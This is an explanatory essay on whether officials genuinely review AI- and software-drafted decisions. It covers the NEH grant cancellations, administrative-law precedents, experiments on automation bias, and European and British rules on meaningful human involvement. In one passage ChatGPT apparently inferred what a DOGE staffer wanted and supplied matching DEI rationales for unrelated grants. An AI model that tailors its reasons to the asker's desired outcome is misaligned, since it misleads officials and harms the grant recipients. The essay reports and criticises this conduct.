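The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives and museum projects. Its chair awards the grants, normally after a council of private citizens makes recommendations. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients received notices that their grants were over, under the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. In May 2026, Judge McMahon (2026) held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that McDonald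 had not made the decision.

After President Trump ordered an end to federal support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", NEH staff reviewed grants made under President Biden and rated their connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or none.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox went back to the grants that staff had rated as unconnected and entered their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI and requested an answer of under 120 characters beginning with "Yes" or "No". He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

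The results were often absurd. One project would have digitised old medical books with paper flaps so that readers could lift the flaps on screen. ChatGPT linked the project to DEI because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Judge McMahon suspected that the model had inferred what Fox was looking for and produced reasons to match, which is the danger of asking for reasons after choosing the outcome.

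McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for ending grants where the rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from email accounts outside the agency. McDonald's role was to let them use his name. Some of his senior staff learned of the terminations only afterwards. The agency's chief information officer told one recipient that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

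One version, addressed to "Dear NEH Grantee", gave several reasons: the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, it failed to comply with its terms, and the agency was redirecting money towards the president's agenda. The officials had made no finding that any particular recipient had broken the terms, so a recipient who sent proof of compliance would have been answering a charge that nobody had investigated. Some of the grants had not started, such as Elizabeth Kadetsky's US$60,000 for a book about a temple theft in 1962. The letter did not mention the DEI rationale, which was the actual ground for 1,057 of the terminations.

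The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, but his email, his deputy's testimony and DOGE's own messages indicated that he had not. Judge McMahon ruled that DOGE had decided which grants to end and had no legal authority to do so. She also found violations of free speech and equal protection, which would have made the terminations unlawful even if McDonald had chosen every grant himself.

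The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices (Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*) and barred it from spending the money elsewhere (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, 2026). The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported at the time that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

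McDonald's letters would also fail the Australian majority's test, because he had reached the opposite conclusion about some of the grants to the one in the letters. The finding that the signatory had made no decision helped the American recipients, who wanted to be rid of their letters, but hurt Pintarich, who wanted to keep what his letter gave him.

### Whose decision it is when officials share the work

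McDonald's letters were not unlawful merely because other people had written them. Courts have long accepted that no minister or agency head could personally decide every case.

The leading British authority is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War, the government took over a food company's factory by a letter that a civil servant signed. The company objected that the Commissioners of Works, who formally held the power, had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, for the Court of Appeal, answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to personally, so responsible officials act for them, and an official's decision is in law the minister's own. If a minister leaves an important decision to someone too junior, Parliament can hold the minister to account.

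Under the *Carltona* principle, a letter in a minister's name can be valid even if the minister has never heard of the recipient, but an official in the department must still have made the decision. If a program had picked the factory in *Carltona* and printed the letter unprompted, no official would have made a decision that could count as the minister's.

Parliament can also reserve a decision for the minister. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. Under the law, the Secretary of State made detention orders, but a junior minister could sign them. The judges thought the law separated these two steps deliberately. A junior minister's signature on the order was therefore valid, but it did not show that the Secretary of State had considered the case, and the detention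 had been unlawful.

American courts began from a stricter position. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. They alleged that he had not read the evidence or considered their arguments, and had only consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear". To "hear", the Secretary had to consider the evidence before deciding, but examiners could collect it and staff could sift and analyse it.

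Staff help of this kind differs from handing the decision to outsiders. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeal court in Washington held that officials may normally pass their powers to subordinates, but need clear authority from Congress to pass them to anyone outside the agency. If McDonald had treated DOGE's spreadsheet as advice, gone through it, kept the grants he thought worthwhile and approved the rest of the list, the argument that outsiders had made the decision would have been much weaker. It might have been weaker even if he had only skimmed the list and agreed, since courts find it hard to detect when the right official has merely rubber-stamped a decision.

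### Why courts rarely ask what an official was thinking

The stockyard dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. By *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the firms had questioned the Secretary under oath about how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened. He reasoned that nobody may cross-examine judges about how they reached a judgment, and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

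The two rulings are in tension because the Secretary has to consider the evidence, but the people affected usually cannot ask him whether he did. There are sensible reasons for this limit. Agencies make millions of decisions, and officials who had to testify about each disputed one would have little time to decide new cases. Officials questioned about their past thinking also tend to remember it as more orderly than it was, whereas under *Chenery* courts look to the reasons the agency gave at the time. Still, the rule most disadvantages people who receive boilerplate letters, because those letters contain no individual reasoning for a court to examine.

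In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court indicated that courts may still question officials who left no formal findings. If there are findings, there must first be a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents and said they were the whole record. None explained how the grants had been chosen. Judge McMahon ordered a proper search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents, including the material on ChatGPT. The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. McMahon relied on a 2019 case about the US census in which the Supreme Court had refused to accept a contrived explanation.

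Establishing who had decided took a year of litigation by national scholarly associations and a writers' guild. Someone refused a heating grant doesn't have those resources. Pintarich's case was also unusual because the agency itself offered evidence of its officer's thoughts, which helped its case. If an agency may rely on an officer's state of mind to avoid being bound by a letter, it seems only fair to let recipients ask about it too.

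The hardest case is an officer who clicks "approve" on a whole batch of cases at once. This officer does more than Celantano, who never considered the interest, but less than an officer who studies the file. There is some mental process, even if it is only the thought that the batch looks normal. The Australian majority did not have to decide how much thought is enough, though data protection law has its own tests for that.

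### Germany's answer

German law takes a more direct approach by not always requiring a signature. The federal Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a written decision to carry the signature or printed name of a responsible official, but section 37(5) lifts this requirement for decisions issued with the help of automatic equipment. Such a letter can therefore omit the name and avoid suggesting that the head of the office has read the file. The agency may also express the content in codes if an accompanying explanation lets the recipient understand it unambiguously.

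Section 35a, in force since 2017, goes further and allows a machine to issue a decision with no human involved, but only if another legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an area, such as exam marking, where courts largely accept the agency's own judgement. Cancelling interest because it seems fair would fall outside the section. Deciding whether M. Keller's £750 was a "regular" payment might fall within it, because a German court could review the meaning of that word in full, even though applying it to a bank statement takes some judgement.

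The Act is stricter about reasons. Section 39(2) no. 3 allows an agency to omit them when it issues many similar decisions or uses automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the individual case do not call for them. Omitting them may be harmless when a program grants exactly what the applicant asked for, but the exception should rarely apply to a refusal. The Act also requires an agency that uses automatic equipment to consider important facts that the person reported and the automated process would miss.

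Germany has separate codes with similar rules for tax and social benefits. Under both the Act and the tax code, a decision takes effect with the content the agency announced to the recipient. A German court would therefore probably have started with how a reasonable person would read Pintarich's letter, much as Justice Kerr did. The tax office could have tried to correct the payout figure as an obvious slip, or to withdraw the decision on the limited grounds the code allows. But it would have had to justify taking back what it had told him, and Celantano's evidence that he never meant to cancel the interest would not have been enough to do that.

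## Experiments on how well people check machine output

Courts can ask whether an official considered a case, but they rarely learn how likely that official was to notice a mistake in it. Most experiments on how well people notice such mistakes involve doctors, though a few use tasks similar to the work of a benefits office or a court.

Suppose software has drafted the refusal of the heating grant, counting M. Keller's £750 as a regular payment, and J. Marsh has to approve it. The mistake could get past Marsh in three ways:

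- Not looking: Marsh approves the draft without opening the bank statement.
- Looking and trusting: Marsh opens the statement, sees a single payment, and assumes that the program had grounds for calling it regular.
- Looking without the means to know: Marsh opens the statement, but the file holds only the one for March, so it cannot show whether Keller pays every month.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Strictly, the term covers only officers who look at the evidence and still trust the machine, not those who never saw the evidence or whose file contains none. This matters in practice because an extra hour of checking would not put the April statement in Marsh's file.

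### Doctors and drafted replies

The experiment that most resembles signing a drafted letter comes from medicine. Some American clinics use software that drafts replies to patients' online messages, which a doctor can edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites 18 of these drafts and planted false statements or harmful omissions in four of them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the doctors missed two thirds of these errors on average.

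According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the error in each faulty draft, and seven to nine (35 to 45 per cent) sent the draft unchanged. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that only one doctor caught all four errors. Yet three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

The figures imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four doctors made edits but left the error in. An agency that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those doctors as having checked the draft. The unedited drafts are harder to interpret, because a doctor may have skimmed the draft or read it closely and believed it. The experiment therefore shows how often review failed, but not always why. It was also small, and no real patient depended on the replies.

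In daily practice, clinicians have left most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. On average, clinicians used 20 per cent of the drafts available to them. The time they took to read and answer a message hardly changed (260 seconds before the trial, 268 during it), although those who completed surveys reported less mental strain and exhaustion.

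Other live trials had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also found that use was low and that drafts almost always needed editing.

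These results are compatible with Biro's. Clinicians who reject four drafts out of five may still miss an error in the fifth, and the live trials measured how many drafts clinicians used, not how many errors they missed. The clinicians at Stanford could also click a button to start with a blank reply, a choice that an officer whose system produces every refusal from a draft may not have.

Careful checking can also take more time than it saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing their own answer. Where that is true, a drafting tool can save time only if its users check less.

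### False statements and missing ones

Some kinds of review work very well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that writes medical notes. It reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. People who correct dictated notes can usually tell what is right, because they can play the recording or remember the patient. Many of the errors are probably also easy to see, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

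Errors by language models are less conspicuous, whether they are invented statements or omissions of something the patient said. The figures in O´Kane and colleagues' review allow a rough comparison:

| | Invented statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1.47% of sentences in the note | 3.45% of sentences in the transcript |
| Share that could cause major harm | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per 1,000 sentences | about 6.5 (of the note) | about 5.8 (of the transcript) |

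The numbers in the last row are close, but a transcript is usually much longer than the note made from it. Serious omissions are therefore probably more common per consultation than serious inventions.

Omissions are also harder to spot, because a checker has to read the source to find them, as with the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews. If the woman had written on her application that her brother was repaying a loan, and the draft refusal left this out, Marsh could check every sentence of the draft against the file, find each figure correct, and still approve the wrong decision.

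### When a citation reassures

Linking each statement to its source can make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how such links affect doctors' judgement. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system built for the study, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

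Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With CORA's help the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. What they thought of the citations made a large difference:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
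| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The cases in the bottom row come close to testing only whether people who look at the passages trust them. The physicians had to rate the passages, so they looked at them, and they had already answered correctly on their own, though some may have guessed. When a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, about two thirds of them gave up their own.

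There were only 48 such cases, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. A physician who already doubted an answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's, so the citation need not have caused the change. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in an office. The draft refusal could link "£750 from M. Keller" to the entry on the bank statement. Marsh would click the link, find the payment and feel reassured, although the entry confirms only the amount, not whether the payment is regular.

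*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. In fairly clear-cut situations, they followed 84.7 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers, but also 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones. They followed 90 per cent of the incorrect answers when the chatbot posed as a friendly colleague, and 9.1 per cent when it appeared in the name of the health department. The groups in this comparison may have been tiny, since one answer in eleven is 9.1 per cent.

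### Law students checking debt claims

The recent experiment closest to an official's work concerns debt collection in California. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. The court should grant one only if the papers meet the legal requirements. Only 6 per cent of people sued over debts in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so the court's check is often the only one.

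Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined how well the court checked requests for default judgment without AI. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements, in a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy up old debts. The court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of these cases and reduced the amount in 10 per cent, and 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

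The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked from the files alone, while the other also saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with the relevant quotation or table highlighted in the original document.

The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26 per cent faster. They gained most where they had to search long documents for one fact. For example, they made 62 per cent fewer errors in checking the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, although they accepted some that the unaided students avoided.

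AI did not help the students find every kind of fault. Six cases had a faulty record of who had owned the debt, and each group found only half of them. The students with AI found faults in debtors' addresses in one fewer case than the students without it.

The students probably resisted bad advice better than the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study because a quotation from the file often answers the question. If the law requires the company to state the date of the last payment, a student can see the date on the page. A physician has to apply a passage in a dermatology textbook to a patient, and may apply it wrongly. Many official decisions depend on facts in documents, such as wages, dates and the number of children. For these decisions, a precise link should help an officer a good deal, but it would help much less in judging whether Kimia Khosravi would leave Canada after her course.

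The study mostly tests whether students looked at the evidence and whether they trusted the tool, because the evidence was in the files and they had time to read it. They also had a checklist of the requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Students without the tool rejected more bad claims than the court had, so the experiment may understate how much the tool would help hurried staff. It may also understate how often hurried staff would accept the tool's mistakes.

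In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts, assessed rulings drafted by language models. They found wrongly composed panels, misplaced reasoning and a legal provision that did not exist. The best models' drafts looked authentic at first glance, and the judges warned that this "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. The judges were experts whose whole task was to find faults, so their results are weak evidence of how well an officer approving dozens of drafts a day would catch the same errors.

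### Officials and algorithmic advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public administration with three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

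The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, although civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways.

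The experiments tested for automation bias by comparing advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, so someone who believed every memo, whoever wrote it, would show no bias. The results therefore do not suggest that officials will catch a program's mistakes. They do suggest that officials might accept doubtful refusals more readily when the applicant fits a stereotype. An average would hide this risk if the office changed a reasonable share of the program's proposals overall.

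Evidence from a working agency is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where software gave staff a risk score for each call. The software displayed some scores wrongly, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though departing from a score could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could also see the details of the allegation, which gave them some means of telling when a score did not fit.

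Thea Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public about their use of such tools. The Living Library's summary, *From satisficing to artificing*, reports that they most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely just deferred to it. But interviews reveal only what people notice about themselves, and three quarters of Biro's doctors had thought the drafts safe.

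Research on caseworkers using generative AI has only begun. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Caseworkers who need this help probably can't tell in advance which answers are accurate.

### What the average effect measures

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the formula is:

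> g = (average with people and AI together − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show how this happens:

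| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people rejected so much good advice that they scored below the AI alone. With the birds, they could judge when to overrule the AI. The same pattern held across the collection. People working with AI outperformed people alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

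This is a problem for an agency that adds an officer to correct a program that is usually more accurate than the officer. The students in Worledge and colleagues' study did not fit the pattern, however. The AI alone beat the unaided students on all seven requirements, but students with the AI beat the AI alone on six of them, by small margins that were not statistically significant. The students could check the AI's output against the page, which may be why they did not lower its score.

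The meta-analysis does not measure how many of a machine's errors people catch, and its results don't show whether reviewers never looked at the output or looked and trusted it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a reviewer could lower average accuracy and still be worth having if they stopped the few most damaging decisions. They also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better of person or machine alone.

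About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The experiments also predate most research on letters drafted by language models. The later reviews by Hu and colleagues and by O'Kane and colleagues cover drafting, but only in medicine, and they summarise varied studies without calculating an overall effect.

### From clinics to agencies

Several differences suggest that officials would miss more than the people in these experiments, the clearest being that officials have less time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research finding that time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on software. O'Kane and colleagues report a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit the draft note of a consultation. The court staff in Los Angeles have less time than that for a whole debt file, and a busy Florida caseworker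 has about 17 minutes for everything a case requires.

Officers also get less feedback than doctors. A patient who receives a baffling reply can write back to the same doctor the same day. But when 94 per cent of people sued over a debt never respond, staff who missed a defect seldom hear about it. The same must be true of many benefit refusals, and an officer who never learns of a mistake has little reason to check the next draft more closely.

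Studies have found that people rely less blindly on software when they have to answer for the result. An officer approving a letter that goes out under somebody else's name may therefore check it less carefully than a doctor replying to a known patient under the doctor's own name. But an officer whose decisions regularly go before a tribunal may be more careful than a volunteer in a simulation.

The experiments were also short. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered 16 questions and the law students reviewed 12 cases, while an officer may handle the same type of letter for years. Officers with long experience may learn where the program goes wrong, as LaQuetta Anderson's colleagues in Florida could have learned about the income database, but they may also stop reading the letters.

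Findings from members of the public need the most caution. The Dutch experiments found selective adherence among ordinary participants but not among civil servants, who had just lived through a national scandal about discrimination. Officials elsewhere may not behave like either group.

None of these studies gave working officials AI-drafted refusals with planted errors and counted how many they signed. The share of errors they missed would probably depend on the kind of error. It might well be lower than the two thirds that the doctors missed if the draft gave a wrong income figure with a link to the payslip, and higher if the draft left out a loan repayment.

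## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

In Europe, data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, gives certain rights only to people whose cases a machine decided alone. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how much a human reviewer must do before a decision counts as a person's. This threshold is usually called meaningful human involvement.

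### What an agency gains from a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Disputes about benefits, taxes and visas are therefore likely to depend on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

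European regulators read the article as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A welfare office has no contract with its applicants, and consent means little when applicants would lose the benefit by refusing. An agency therefore usually needs a statute of the kind section 35a of the German Act requires. Without one, it can lawfully use the program only if somebody genuinely reviews the results.

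The United Kingdom has relaxed the ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). A British agency may now let a program refuse a grant without a person's approval if it offers safeguards. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission in September 2026, explains these safeguards in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The agency must inform recipients about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person review it if they ask. It normally has a month to respond.

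Tighter limits remain for health and other sensitive data. An agency can let a machine alone decide disability claims only with the claimant's explicit consent, or with legal authority together with a ground of substantial public interest.

An agency that can point to a human reviewer avoids all of these duties, so a reviewer who adds nothing could leave the recipient less informed than if there had been no reviewer. Under the UK draft guidance, an agency that openly automates a decision has to tell the recipient which aspects of their case influenced the result, and whether data from another organisation did. The woman refused a heating grant would then learn about the £750. If J. Marsh had clicked "approve", the agency would not have this duty, and the woman would have to rely on whatever reasons administrative law required.

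Agencies also cannot rely on appeals to meet the threshold. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the recipient requests afterwards. If nobody reviewed the original refusal, it is still a solely automated decision, even if an officer would reconsider it carefully on request.

### Four tests for a reviewer

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017, revised in 2018, under which an organisation cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a program's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

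The EU's Court of Justice widened the ban in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had turned down a loan application after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation of the score, and the lender couldn't have given one.

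This matters to an agency that gets fraud scores or eligibility ratings from a contractor or another department. If officers refuse nearly everyone with a bad score, the supplier may be making automated decisions without realising it. The Court looked at how far the outcome depended on the score, whereas the Australian judges in Pintarich's case asked whether an officer had reached a conclusion. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show strong reliance, because an officer may have studied every file and agreed with an accurate score.

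The British test is now partly in the legislation itself. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out criteria for the person involved, who should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
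- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. On this reading, a caseworker who only entered a family's income, as many in Florida may have done, would not make the result a human decision.

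The guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator had indicated that it would publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

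One passage in the draft could exclude many templated notices from the rules, which cover simple software as well as AI. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's payment system that rejects a type of card. A program that compares £2,140 with a limit of £1,900 looks similar. A program that works out whether M. Keller's payment was "regular" is evaluating someone's finances, so it is closer to the draft's example of a lettings platform that judges would-be tenants. An agency could describe the whole refusal as a simple comparison and overlook the judgement that produced one of the figures.

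The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025 after a consultation. The guidance groups its questions for organisations under four headings (people, technology and design, process, and governance). The regulator's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review. Reviewers must weigh all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation draft suggested ways to check the reviewers, such as monitoring how often they reject the output and planting errors for them to find, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic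 decisions* (2025).

California's privacy regulator has set out its test in binding regulations. Their duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To avoid these duties, a company needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations bind businesses, not public agencies, so they are useful here only as a comparison.

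The tests overlap a good deal, but they differ on information and time:

| What a reviewer needs | EU guidelines | UK draft | Dutch guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To change the decision | To override the output | To change the decision |
| Competence | Yes | Must understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Yes | Must be able to interpret the output |
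| Information | All relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including those the program did not use | The output and other relevant information |
| Time | Not mentioned | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum length | Time pressure can undermine a review | Not mentioned |
| Actual consideration | Yes | Yes, in every case | Yes | Yes |

The row on information could decide the heating case if the woman had mentioned her brother's loan on her form and the program had not used that information. A reviewer who has to consider everything relevant must read the form. The UK draft's wording, taken literally, might require the reviewer to check only the data that the program used.

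### Two hundred refusals a day

Now suppose that Marsh approves 200 drafted refusals a day, is well trained in the rules and has the authority to change any draft. A working day of seven and a half hours allows an average of two and a quarter minutes for each refusal. Marsh opens the file for 40 applications and spends six minutes on each. That leaves about 79 seconds for each of the other 160, in which Marsh reads the draft and clicks "approve". On a typical day Marsh changes two drafts, an override rate of 1 per cent.

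The tests would probably come out as follows:

| Test | The 40 files Marsh opened | The 160 drafts Marsh only read |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Pass, if Marsh considered all the relevant data | Fail, because Marsh did not consider the underlying data |
| UK draft | Pass, ideally with a record of each review | Fail, because reviewing other cases does not help these recipients |
| Dutch guidance | Arguable, depending on the time pressure and what the file contains | Fail |
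| California, if a company did the same | Pass | Fail, because Marsh analysed nothing beyond the output |

Marsh has enough authority and competence throughout, so more training would not fix the 160 approvals. They fail because Marsh never looked at the evidence. They might still count as decisions under *Pintarich*, since Marsh did form the thought "refuse" before each letter went out. Approving a whole batch with a single click would be harder still to defend under tests that require consideration of each case.

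The agency can fairly reply that 79 seconds is sometimes enough. If the scheme closed on 31 March and the screen shows an application stamped 9 April, Marsh can see everything relevant at a glance, unless the applicant gave an excuse that the rules allow. None of the tests sets a minimum review time, so 200 approvals a day is not automatically too many, but it is too many when each refusal depends on reading a bank statement.

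The agency could also say that Marsh rarely changes a draft because the program is rarely wrong. Agreement alone proves little. In 2019 the British regulator warned that decisions may in effect be solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A log showing which files Marsh opened would therefore help or harm the agency's case, depending on whether its reviewers do their job.

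In Britain, the agency could keep its pace by treating the 160 refusals as automated and offering the safeguards. Since it cannot predict which files Marsh will open, the simplest option would be to offer the safeguards to all 200 recipients. To keep the same pace, an EU agency would need more reviewers or a statute that authorises automated refusals.

Recent enforcement does not settle Marsh's case. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for using software to deactivate the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customers rated them poorly. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", which makes the case easier than one with an overworked reviewer. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports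 that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber has since changed its practices and has appealed. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### Employers who thought people were deciding

The best evidence on overworked reviewers comes from recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the British regulator talked to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, about software that scores job applicants (Inside Privacy, 2026). Most thought the software only supported decisions. Their hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

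The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that employers were in practice using tools that score job applicants to make solely automated decisions. Managers facing a large number of applications concentrated on people with high scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest. In the ICO's case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

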